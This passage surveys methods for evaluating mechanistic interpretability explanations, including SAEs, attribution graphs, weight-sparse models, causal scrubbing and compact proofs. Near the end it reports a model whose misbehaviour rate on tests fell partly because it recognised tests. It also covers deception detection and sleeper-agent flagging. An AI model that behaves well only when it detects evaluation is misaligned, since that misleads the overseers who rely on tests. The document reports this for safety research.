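The problem still affects new methods. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares its own search method with Matryoshka Attribution and finds that most of Matryoshka Attribution's lead in CPR on MIB comes from overshooting the full model. On the paper's own tasks, Matryoshka Attribution had the best CPR for faithfulness but the worst CMD.

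A circuit could also match a model's average logit difference over a set of prompts without reproducing the model's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore scores MIB circuits separately on prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. Llama-3.1, for example, gets 122 of the 586 hard ARC test questions wrong.

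## Running the tests on learned features and sparse-weight models

Most of the components that Rai and colleagues examined promote wrong tokens along with the right one, so a hypothesis that gives each component a single role will be inaccurate. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and therefore spreads each concept over many of them. In response, some researchers learn new units from the model's activations and build circuits from them, while others train a different kind of model whose own neurons are easier to interpret.

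### Features and error terms

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. For an activation $x$,

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is its strength (zero for most features on any given input) and $b$ is a constant. The error term $\epsilon(x)$ is whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Suppose the activation is (3.1, 3.9), $b$ is zero, and the only active feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a strength of 5. The feature supplies (3, 4), and the error term is (0.1, −0.1). Nobody tells the SAE what its features should mean, so researchers label them afterwards, mainly by looking at the texts that activate them.

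In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) treated every feature and every error term as a node. They studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. For example, the model should prefer "does" to "do" after "The athlete that the managers like". Each prompt has a partner whose subject differs in number. The researchers estimated every node's effect from gradients averaged between the two prompts, much as EAP-IG does, and kept the nodes whose effect exceeded a threshold.

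To measure faithfulness, they replaced each activation outside the circuit with its mean and used the same ratio as the MIB benchmark, where the full model scores 1. For comparison, they built circuits from neurons in the same way.

| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Features and error terms needed for most of the performance | about 100 | about 500 |
| Neurons needed for half of the performance | about 1,500 | about 50,000 |

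These counts are biased in favor of the features, because a neuron contributes one number whereas an error term is a whole vector. If an SAE had learned nothing, its error terms would contain the entire activations, and a circuit made of them would be faithful without explaining anything. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this and repeated the test without error terms. Removing the error terms from the attention layers and MLPs did moderate damage, but removing them from the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited how faithful any circuit could be. The model therefore uses some information that the features don't capture.

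The scores also leave out the first third of each circuit, because early features tend to respond to specific words and the test sentences used different words from the ones that produced the circuit. To keep the labelling manageable, the researchers interpreted much smaller circuits by hand, with 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. Each had a faithfulness of 0.21, meaning it accounted for about a fifth of the model's performance. In both models, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs, while others carry that information past the end of the relative clause.

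To test completeness, Marks and colleagues ablated the circuit and measured the faithfulness of the rest of the model, which should be 0 if the circuit is complete. Ablating a few feature nodes was enough to eliminate the model's performance, even with all the error terms intact. With neurons, they had to ablate hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

This test checks only one subset, $K = C$ in the notation of Wang and colleagues, so an incomplete circuit can pass it. Suppose component A feeds two duplicate components, B and D, and either duplicate is enough for a logit difference of 4. The proposed circuit contains only A and B. Removing both lowers the full model's logit difference to 0, because D has lost its input, so the circuit looks complete. But removing only B lowers the circuit's logit difference to 0 and leaves the model's at 4. The result for features could arise in the same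 way if a few features that detect the subject's number feed many later ones that the circuit omits.

None of these scores measures whether the feature labels are correct. Crowdworkers rated Pythia's features as more interpretable than its neurons, but that is a judgement about readability. An application in the same paper provides some indirect evidence for the labels. The researchers took a classifier that had learned to classify professions from data in which gender predicted the profession perfectly, and ablated the features that a person judged irrelevant to the task. The classifier then generalised better, which would be unlikely if the labels were badly wrong.

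### Replacing the MLPs

SAE features describe activations but not the steps between them, so tracing one feature's effect on another still means going through the model's MLPs. A transcoder avoids this by learning to predict an MLP's output from its input, as a sum of sparse features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic use a cross-layer version. Each of its features takes its input from the residual stream at a single layer, but helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained these transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

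Substituting the predictions for all the MLP outputs gives a replacement model. With the research model's largest transcoder, which had 10 million features, the replacement and the original agreed on the most likely next token for about 50% of test prompts. The researchers used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Running the full replacement is the most demanding of their tests, because errors from earlier layers carry into the input of each later layer.

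To analyse a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They add each layer's error back as a constant and freeze the attention weights and normalisation at their values on that prompt. The outputs then match the original model's exactly by construction, so faithfulness on the unmodified prompt is no evidence for the explanation. The match can fail when something upstream changes. Suppose an MLP outputs 5 and the transcoder predicts 4.2, so the error term is 0.8. If a change upstream moves the MLP's output to 2 and the transcoder's prediction to 3, the local replacement gives 3.8, which is wrong by 1.8.

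### What the graph scores measure

The analysis produces an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the output logits. An edge's weight is the source's activation multiplied by a fixed connection strength, and the weights of the edges into a feature add up to its total input. Error nodes have no inputs, because nothing in the graph explains where they come from.

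Two scores, as defined in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), measure how much of the computation runs through error nodes. The replacement score is the share of paths from the tokens to the logits that run entirely through features. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens, averaged over nodes in proportion to their influence on the logits. Both scores use the absolute values of the edge weights.

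Suppose the logit gets 50% of its input from feature F, 30% from feature G and 20% from an error node. F gets 60% of its own input from tokens and 40% from another error node, while G gets all of its input from tokens. The replacement score is

$$0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.60$$

For completeness, the logit has a weight of 1, F has 0.5 and G has 0.3:

$$\frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 1}{1 + 0.5 + 0.3} = 0.78$$

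This completeness score measures how much of the nodes' input the graph explains on one prompt. Computing it involves no ablation, so it doesn't show whether the graph and the model would respond in the same way to losing several components together, which is what Wang and colleagues mean by completeness. The graph can score 1 even though it leaves out any backup feature that becomes active only after another feature is ablated.

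The completeness and replacement scores can differ considerably. On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, scored 0.78 and 0.37. Path length is a likely reason. If features explain 80% of the input at every step, a two-step path retains 64% and a four-step path retains 41%. On another prompt, paths averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the ordinary ones.

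Shorter paths are easier to read, but the original model may not compute its answer that way. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the ordinary transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features at the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues concede that if the original model builds up its answer in stages, the shorter graph misrepresents the mechanism. A higher replacement score can therefore come with a less accurate account of the model's steps.

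The graphs are also too large to read in full, so researchers prune them and count the removed nodes as errors. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. The default setting reduced the graph to 55 nodes and the score to 0.70.

### Perturbing the original model

The graph describes a substitute model, so Ameisen and colleagues test its claims by changing features in the original model. Haiku's graph for "36+59=" has one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a final 6 disrupted the last-digit pathway and left the others mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. Adding 9 to itself would give a final 8. If suppressing the features for a final 9 likewise made the model add 6 to itself, the answer should be 92, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading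 much into the exact numbers.

They also checked the graphs more systematically by ablating every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. The graphs' estimates of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. This is reasonably strong evidence that the graphs identify which features matter to which, but several choices made agreement more likely. The tests keep attention frozen, as the graphs do, so direct effects follow from fixed weights and are almost certain to appear. Only the indirect effects really test the graphs. In the case studies, the researchers usually changed groups of features together, often set them to negative values instead of zero, and reported the layer range with the largest effect.

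A stricter test is to apply the same perturbation to the local replacement and the original model, then compare how their activations change. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers, particularly in the size of the change. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, although they do better on the graph scores for replacement and completeness.

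Freezing attention also prevents attribution graphs from explaining why a head attends to a particular token, which the earlier methods could do. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", an induction head finds "Sally" because it followed "Aunt" before. The graph shows only that information flows from "Sally" to the output. Ameisen and colleagues say this case might even count as a regression. The low combined scores for induction came largely from wrong assumptions about queries and keys, which these graphs leave out.

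### Evaluations since then

Later projects report scores in a similar range or higher. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) tests a new way of choosing which features are active and reports a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902 on 100 prompts. With the same number of active features, this method scored only 0.04 higher on replacement and 0.008 higher on completeness than choosing features separately in each layer.

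These scores can also rank methods differently from reconstruction error, which dictionaries are trained to reduce. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, the dictionary with the highest replacement and completeness scores on 300 conversations had a slightly worse reconstruction error than a standard dictionary (0.167 against 0.162).

Agreement on the top token depends heavily on the prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that, on its own task prompts, a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model agreed with the original 98.7% of the time. The paper concludes that poor transcoders weren't the reason it found no circuit for one of its tasks at that size. But as Ameisen and colleagues stress, a replacement can produce the same token as the original by a different mechanism, so agreement alone can't rule out poor transcoders.

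The most serious challenge is to the case for using learned features as units at all. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 publicly available transcoders and found that many features closely match a single neuron. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these features account for more than half of all feature activations. Only these features reliably reappear when researchers retrain a transcoder from a different random start. The other features match the MLP's local response to small changes less well.

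Shabalin and Piotrowski then built a replacement model from the neurons themselves, keeping only the most active ones in each layer. It did badly until they trained one linear map to correct each layer's output. It then matched the original model's predictions better than the transcoders did, although it reconstructed the activations less accurately. Some of what transcoders learn evidently improves reconstruction without affecting behaviour.

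This seems to conflict with the 50,000 neurons in the earlier table because Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any single coordinate of an activation, including coordinates of the residual stream, whereas Shabalin and Piotrowski keep only neurons inside MLPs and add a trained correction. Learned features still have an advantage for very specific concepts. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did.

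Their results also show that a replacement score is informative only together with the number of active units. A graph that includes every MLP neuron scores 1.0 because it has no error nodes, but nobody could read it. With between 10 and 100 active units per token, one family of transcoders scored higher than neurons and another did not.

Learned features thus let researchers state a readable hypothesis about an existing model and test it on that model. However, the hypothesis no longer has to account for error terms, frozen attention or, in the agreement circuits, the earliest layers. Causal scrubbing would require a tester to replace an error term with its value on another input before calling it unimportant, whereas attribution graphs keep the term at its original value.

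### Training a model with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) object that methods based on learned features hide complicated computations that nobody fully understands, so the circuits may partly reflect the method. At OpenAI, they instead trained transformers in which most weights (the constants that training adjusts) are zero. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many coordinates.

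The researchers trained the models on Python code generated by other language models and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. A node is one neuron, one coordinate of a query, key or value, or one coordinate that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight.

To find a circuit, Gao and colleagues learn an on-off switch for every node by gradient descent, with a penalty for each node that stays on. At every token position, a node that is off takes its mean activation over the training text. The target loss is 0.15, or a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. They also rescale and shift the circuit's final logits to fit the task, and say they are unsure whether this is principled. This kind of adjustment can matter a great deal, as it would have for the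 scrubbed parenthesis checker.

Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in dense models with the same loss on the training text. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's as its value, so it attends to the opening mark and copies its type. The query appeared to be constant, so the researchers tested this by fixing it across the whole training text. The loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero.

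Another circuit determines whether a list ends with "]" or "]]", a task similar to checking balanced parentheses. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens, much as head 0.0 averages parentheses in Redwood Research's model, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. If this explanation is right, the model should wrongly close a long nested list with "]", because two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40. The intact model did make this mistake. It also closed a flat list with "]]" when an earlier comment contained unmatched open brackets. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists.

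Successful predictions about new inputs are stronger evidence than a small circuit that reaches its target loss. But the researchers chose the three circuits by hand for their apparent simplicity and worked on each for about a day. In the bracket circuit, they also removed some apparently redundant nodes and rescaled others to compensate. They warn that careless rescaling can hide superposition.

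### Where these circuits fall short of causal scrubbing

In an appendix, Gao and colleagues state that their circuits are "not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing", which requires activations with the same meaning to be interchangeable. They approximated this requirement by forcing every node in a circuit to take one of two values. For example, if a node's two values are 0.2 and 1.0 and the cut-off is halfway between them at 0.6, activations of 0.7 and 1.3 both become 1.0. The circuit should still work if all that matters is whether the node is on or off.

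Nodes could often be reduced to two values, but the results were noisy and varied between tasks. Allowing more nonzero weights generally made this reduction easier but made circuits larger, so one measure of interpretability improved while the other worsened. A node that can't be reduced to two values can still be easy to understand. For example, one node in the bracket circuit has three levels, one each for text outside a list, in a flat list and in a nested list. Causal scrubbing could test that claim directly by sorting inputs into those three groups.

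In early experiments, resampling the irrelevant nodes was also a much harder test for the circuits than mean ablation. Gao and colleagues still defend mean ablation, arguing that unusual activations should usually hurt a circuit, so the score is unlikely to be too high. They also argue that measuring the damage from ablating the circuit partly guards against missing variation that the model needs.

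The earlier example with three modules shows why the safeguard is only partial. The intact model adds M1's output $a$ to M2's output $b$, and M3 supplies $0.9b$ only when M2's output is zero. If pruning selects M1 and M3, mean ablation sets M2's output to zero, M3 supplies $0.9b$, and the squared error is 0.01. Ablating M1 and M3 in the full model raises the error from 0 to 1, so the circuit also seems necessary. The circuit passes both checks even though it leaves out M2, which the intact model uses, and includes M3, which the intact model doesn't use.

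The same appendix reports a problem with activation patching, which replaces an activation with the one from the paired prompt. In one task, the model has to track whether a variable is a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so the part of the circuit that copies the name has the same activation on both. Replacing that activation changes nothing, and pruning removes that part without hurting the score, even though the model needs it to look up the variable's type. In early experiments, good scores were much easier to get with this method, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying. The strictness of a resampling test therefore depends on where the replacements come from. Drawing them from the whole training text made the test harder to pass than mean ablation, while drawing them from a matched prompt made it easier.

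Circuits in weight-sparse models have no error terms or frozen attention, because every node and edge belongs to the model itself. A researcher can follow the computation down to single weights. But the published validation uses a weaker replacement test than causal scrubbing, and the conclusions apply to models that nobody would deploy. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. The researchers haven't yet scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

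### Bridges back to a dense model

To apply the method to an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. The training loss penalizes translation errors. It also penalizes differences between the dense model's output and the output of hybrid runs, which start in one model and finish in the other.

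They then tried a form of interchange intervention across the two models. In the sparse model, they took the node that represents the type of quotation mark and calculated how its activation would differ if the string had started with a single mark instead of a double one. They used the bridge to translate that difference and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. They also tried to make the dense model treat a line starting with "return" as if it started with "while". A "while" line should end in a colon, and the probability of a colon rose, but less steeply than the probability of a single mark had in the first experiment.

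Both results come from a single four-layer dense model, and the researchers call them preliminary. They suggest that the dense model has a direction for each of these features, but they don't show that it computes or uses the features through the same steps as the sparse circuit. Testing that would require translating the other nodes and checking whether changing one produces the predicted changes in the rest.

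## How faithful an explanation has to be

Gao and colleagues used a bracket circuit they found in a sparse model to correctly predict the model's mistakes on long lists, even though their circuits don't fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing. Most explanations of trained models fall short on at least one test, so a tester has to decide how large a shortfall is acceptable for a given purpose. Researchers disagree about this, including some who helped develop the tests.

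### Low scores as evidence against an explanation

Buck Shlegeris discussed how to interpret causal scrubbing scores in two comments under Redwood Research's post on the method. He described a score as measuring how good the model would be if it used only the correlations in its input that the explanation names. He had thought he knew how to interpret such scores, but wrote, "I don't really know what those numbers mean". He would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it scored 95%. He gave 20% and 50% as typical results, and thought these explanations should count as partially correct until researchers worked out which kinds of partial correctness are useful. He said they might be good enough for making AI systems safe, or "so wrong as to be basically useless".

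The score depends on the baseline and, as Miller and colleagues showed, on the ablation method, so even 95% isn't a fixed standard. For example, the 93% for experiment 1b on the parenthesis checker falls to 48% if the baseline is a constant guess, scored as 0%.

Shlegeris later reviewed the project and was more pessimistic. He still considered causal scrubbing the most reasonable metric of how much an explanation covers, and he regarded its core contribution as its negative results, which led his team to abandon interpretability research a few months later. He thought nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model, or would. He suspected that the test was rarely adopted because it is annoying to implement and because it makes researchers' explanations look bad (deservedly, in his view).

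The induction experiments support taking low scores seriously. The textbook account scored only 35%, and the researchers then found much of what it was missing.

When Thomas Kwa asked whether this pessimism extended to circuits without labels, another commenter took Shlegeris to mean only explanations that a person can fully understand. Someone could accept Shlegeris's claim and still hope to find a set of components that reliably does the task. The eight heads that carry 98% of a number's influence in GPT-2 small are one such set, though for a very narrow behaviour.

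### Whether the bar is too high

Neel Nanda, who has since led Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, welcomed causal scrubbing in the same thread but worried that it "sets the bar too high for something being a legit circuit". He didn't elaborate, but the experiments suggest an argument for his view. Small errors can compound into a low score even if the explanation is right about each component's main role. An explanation that omits hundreds of minor paths may also be the best short description available, as Variengien thought of the IOI circuit after it scored 50%. Adding those paths would raise the score but make it harder for a reader to understand how the model works.

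Some explanations do pass such tests. In a reply to Shlegeris's review, one commenter reported that published explanations of small networks that do modular arithmetic held up "quite well" when tested. In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around as on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a small transformer solved modular addition with a Fourier transform, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect. Two other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability challenges.

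These successes show that a correct explanation can get a good score. They don't contradict Shlegeris, whose claim excludes toy models. The commenter agreed that consistently poor scores were one reason few people use the test.

According to Wiblin's summary of his July 2025 interview with Nanda, identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should be helpful as long as other techniques fill the gaps. This could still miss about a fifth of the concepts in use (1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19), and the other techniques will fill these gaps only if they don't tend to fail in the same cases.

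### Judging an explanation by its use

Shlegeris and Nanda had opposite complaints about low scores, but both came to recommend judging interpretability by what it helps people do. In his first comment, Shlegeris proposed searching for explanations with high scores and then checking whether they were useful, for instance for constructing inputs that make the model fail. He compared this to how developers train language models to predict text but judge them largely by the quality of what they write. By the time of his review, he thought researchers should skip the faithfulness score and measure performance on practical tasks, such as detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements people use to judge it.

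Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal.

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Nanda's team had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. The team now tests its progress on proxy tasks, measurable tasks chosen because success would be evidence of progress towards a larger goal. It also recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and developing more complex ones only if those fail.

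*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* uses an audit of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its main example. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic researchers found a direction in its activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it, the measured rate rose to about 8%. They had no circuit for how the model recognises a test, but the auditors didn't need one to learn that the 0% was misleading. Nanda (2025), in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, adds that simple steering was more effective here than complex methods.

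The team's other argument comes from its 2024 work on sparse autoencoders, which it compared mainly by reconstruction error and by how few features they used. These scores improved, but nobody could say what a lower error meant in practice, or how low it had to be. The team says it learned far more from proxy tasks. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built on a few autoencoder features would generalise better to unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Loss recovered has the same problem. If it rises from 72% to 80%, researchers still don't know which new tasks the explanation can support.

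However, a useful tool can rest on a false account of the model. Rai and colleagues made Pythia-6.9b close parentheses almost perfectly by strengthening either of two separate sets of four heads. Since both edits work, their success can't show which heads the model normally relies on. In the Sonnet audit, the rise to 8% could have occurred because the model stopped recognising tests, or because subtracting the direction made its behaviour worse for some other reason. Subtracting unrelated directions of the same size would help distinguish the two explanations.

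*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a reply to the DeepMind statement, argues that the new standard will also affect which research survives. It says interpretability methods have extra overhead but compete against methods that ignore a model's internals, so the methods that survive will be those that scored well, whether or not they produced any understanding. It also warns that methods that describe activations in words can invent the thoughts they are supposed to reveal. A commenter on the DeepMind statement objects more broadly that researchers can rarely predict what an important discovery will be useful for.

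These objections are strongest where the eventual use differs from the proxy task. A false explanation may be harmless if a tester can measure the outcome that matters directly. But when the tool will be used on a future model or on rare inputs, nobody can check the outcome in advance, so confidence has to come from the explanation being true.

### Scoring an explanation by what it proves

A mathematical proof is a stricter standard than any score estimated from samples. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use explanations to prove that a model's accuracy is at least some value $b$. They judge an explanation by how close $b$ is to the true accuracy and by how short the proof is.

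Proof length matters because anyone can prove a perfect bound on a model's accuracy without understanding the model, by running it on every input. At the other extreme, proving that accuracy is at least 0% takes no work. An explanation is valuable if it gives a high bound with far less computation than checking every input.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLPs, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. According to their explanation, the head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. The attention weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1. On the input (50, 49, 49, 49), each 49 gets about 0.29 times the weight of the 50, so the 50 receives 1 / (1 + 3 × 0.29), or 53% of the attention.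 On (50, 20, 20, 20), it would receive nearly all of it.

Each proof combines a program that computes $b$ from the model's weights with a general argument that the program's output never exceeds the true accuracy. The proof's length is the number of operations the program performs.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
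| Also treat parts of the model separately | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without an averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first. It uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted mixture of what it would copy from each position. For (7, 3, 9, 5), the program checks simpler inputs such as (7, 7, 9, 5) and (3, 3, 9, 5), which have the same largest number and the same last number. If the model gets all the relevant simpler inputs right, it must also get (7, 3, 9, 5) right. If it fails on any of them, the proof counts (7, 3, 9, 5) as wrong, even though the model may answer it correctly. The accuracy this proof guarantees is therefore almost five percentage points lower.

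The third proof saves more computation by finding the worst case for different parts of the model separately. Suppose the correct answer's lead is the sum of two terms, which are 1 and 9 on one input and 10 and 0 on another. The lead is 10 on both inputs, but if the program finds the smallest value of each term separately, it gets 1 + 0 = 1, a combination that never occurs. The averaging trick reduces this gap. When a term depends mostly on one variable, according to the explanation, the program adds the term's average for each value of that variable to the other term and finds the worst case separately only for the small remainder. This doubled the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

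Gross and colleagues describe such a proof as a pessimal ablation. Causal scrubbing replaces the unexplained parts of a model with random samples, while the proof replaces them with the most damaging values possible. A false step in the explanation can therefore only weaken the proof's bound, whereas in causal scrubbing errors can cancel and raise the explanation's score.

The two kinds of test can give very different impressions of the same explanation. Zeroing the position-dependent part of attention left average accuracy almost unchanged, at 99.93%, so an ordinary ablation supports the claim that position is unimportant. The shorter proofs also rely on this claim, and the best of them guarantees an accuracy of only about 70%. Some of the gap comes from inputs that the model gets right but the proof can't verify without more computation, so the gap doesn't mean that the explanation is 30%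 wrong.

Still, the bound partly depends on faithfulness. Some proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. In these proofs, the bound tended to be tighter for models that came closer to the assumption. In the group where this relationship was clearest, it accounted for 41% of the variation between models.

### Unexplained noise and later extensions

Proofs become much harder when a model has many small, unexplained parts. In the four-number models, the attention scores are the product of several weight matrices. Approximating the product directly gives a small error, but approximating each matrix separately and assuming that the errors combine in the worst way gives an error bound orders of magnitude too large, so the guaranteed accuracy falls to nearly zero.

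Depth adds to the problem. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) bounds the error after layer $l$ by

$$\varepsilon_l \leq K\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l$$

where $K$ is the most that a layer can magnify an existing error and $\delta_l$ is the new error at that layer. If each layer adds 0.01 and can triple what it receives, the bound after ten layers is about 295. The actual error could easily be below 0.1, because real errors rarely line up in the worst direction at every layer. But the proof can't assume this without a reason. Gross and colleagues speculate that in many networks there is no short, understandable reason why random errors fail to build up. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with arguments about what typically happens, which would give up some of the certainty.

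Later projects have extended the method to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used it to settle a dispute between two earlier papers, which had proposed different accounts of the algorithm that networks learn for combining elements of a mathematical group. It proposed a third explanation that unified the two, turned all three into proofs, and found that the new explanation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs. Comparing explanations with each other is a better use of the numbers than comparing them with an arbitrary threshold, since all the explanations cover the same task and are judged by the same standard.

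*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) deals with MLPs, which the original experiment left out. It explains an MLP in a modular addition network as approximating an integral, and aims to bound the MLP's behaviour from its weights without running it on every input. With 10,000 inputs and 65,536 multiplications per input, a full check takes about 655 million operations. Ideally, according to the paper, the work would be proportional to the sum of those two numbers, about 76,000.

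*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* tries to avoid writing each proof by hand. A crosscoder is a variant of a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs activations at many layers from one set of features. The paper shows how to turn a crosscoder into a proof in principle, but the resulting bound is vacuous for a full model, meaning it guarantees nothing useful, and non-vacuous within a single MLP layer. Much of the error comes from several features affecting the same neuron, so the researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty on such overlaps. In one layer of a small story-writing model, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron then preserved 63% of the crosscoder's performance, up from 10% without the penalty.

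### Matching the standard to the purpose

Finding a component to edit requires the least complete explanation. The main test is whether the edit changes the behaviour as intended without changing anything else. A circuit with a low faithfulness score may be enough, especially for strengthening a behaviour. Removing a behaviour is harder because other components may take over, as they do when the Name Movers are removed. For removal, completeness matters more than a high faithfulness score, and the tester should check the edited model on varied prompts.

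To predict behaviour on new inputs, an explanation has to identify the features the model uses, not others that merely coincide with them on the test data. The best evidence that it does is a successful prediction on inputs chosen to separate the two, such as the long nested lists for the bracket circuit. The average score also doesn't show how errors are distributed. An explanation that fails completely on 5% of inputs and works perfectly on the rest may be fine for describing typical behaviour but dangerous for deciding whether to rely on the model for that 5%.

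Ruling out a hidden mechanism is the most demanding use of an explanation, because the claim covers every input. Suppose a model behaves badly only in response to a trigger that appears in one prompt in a million. A test on 2,000 random prompts has about a 0.2% chance of including the trigger. A circuit that omits the mechanism could still score 100% on prompts without the trigger, and that score would be correct for that dataset.

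A proof about average accuracy doesn't solve this unless the bound is extremely tight. In the four-number task, a guarantee of 95.3% allows almost 790,000 wrong answers, and even 99.9% allows nearly 17,000. To exclude a rare failure, the proof would have to cover every input, and researchers would have to define in advance what counts as a failure. Nanda doubts this is achievable, and *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as seeing no "realistic world" in which researchers understand models well enough to give robust guarantees.

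A less ambitious aim is to detect signs of a hidden mechanism rather than prove that none exists. Redwood Research suggested searching for explanations of why a trusted model and a more capable, untrusted one take similar actions, then looking for structural differences that might reveal deception. Nobody would have to understand the explanations, but the method for scoring them would have to be hard to fool. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* reports early evidence that unusual interactions between features could help flag sleeper agents, models trained to misbehave when they encounter a trigger.
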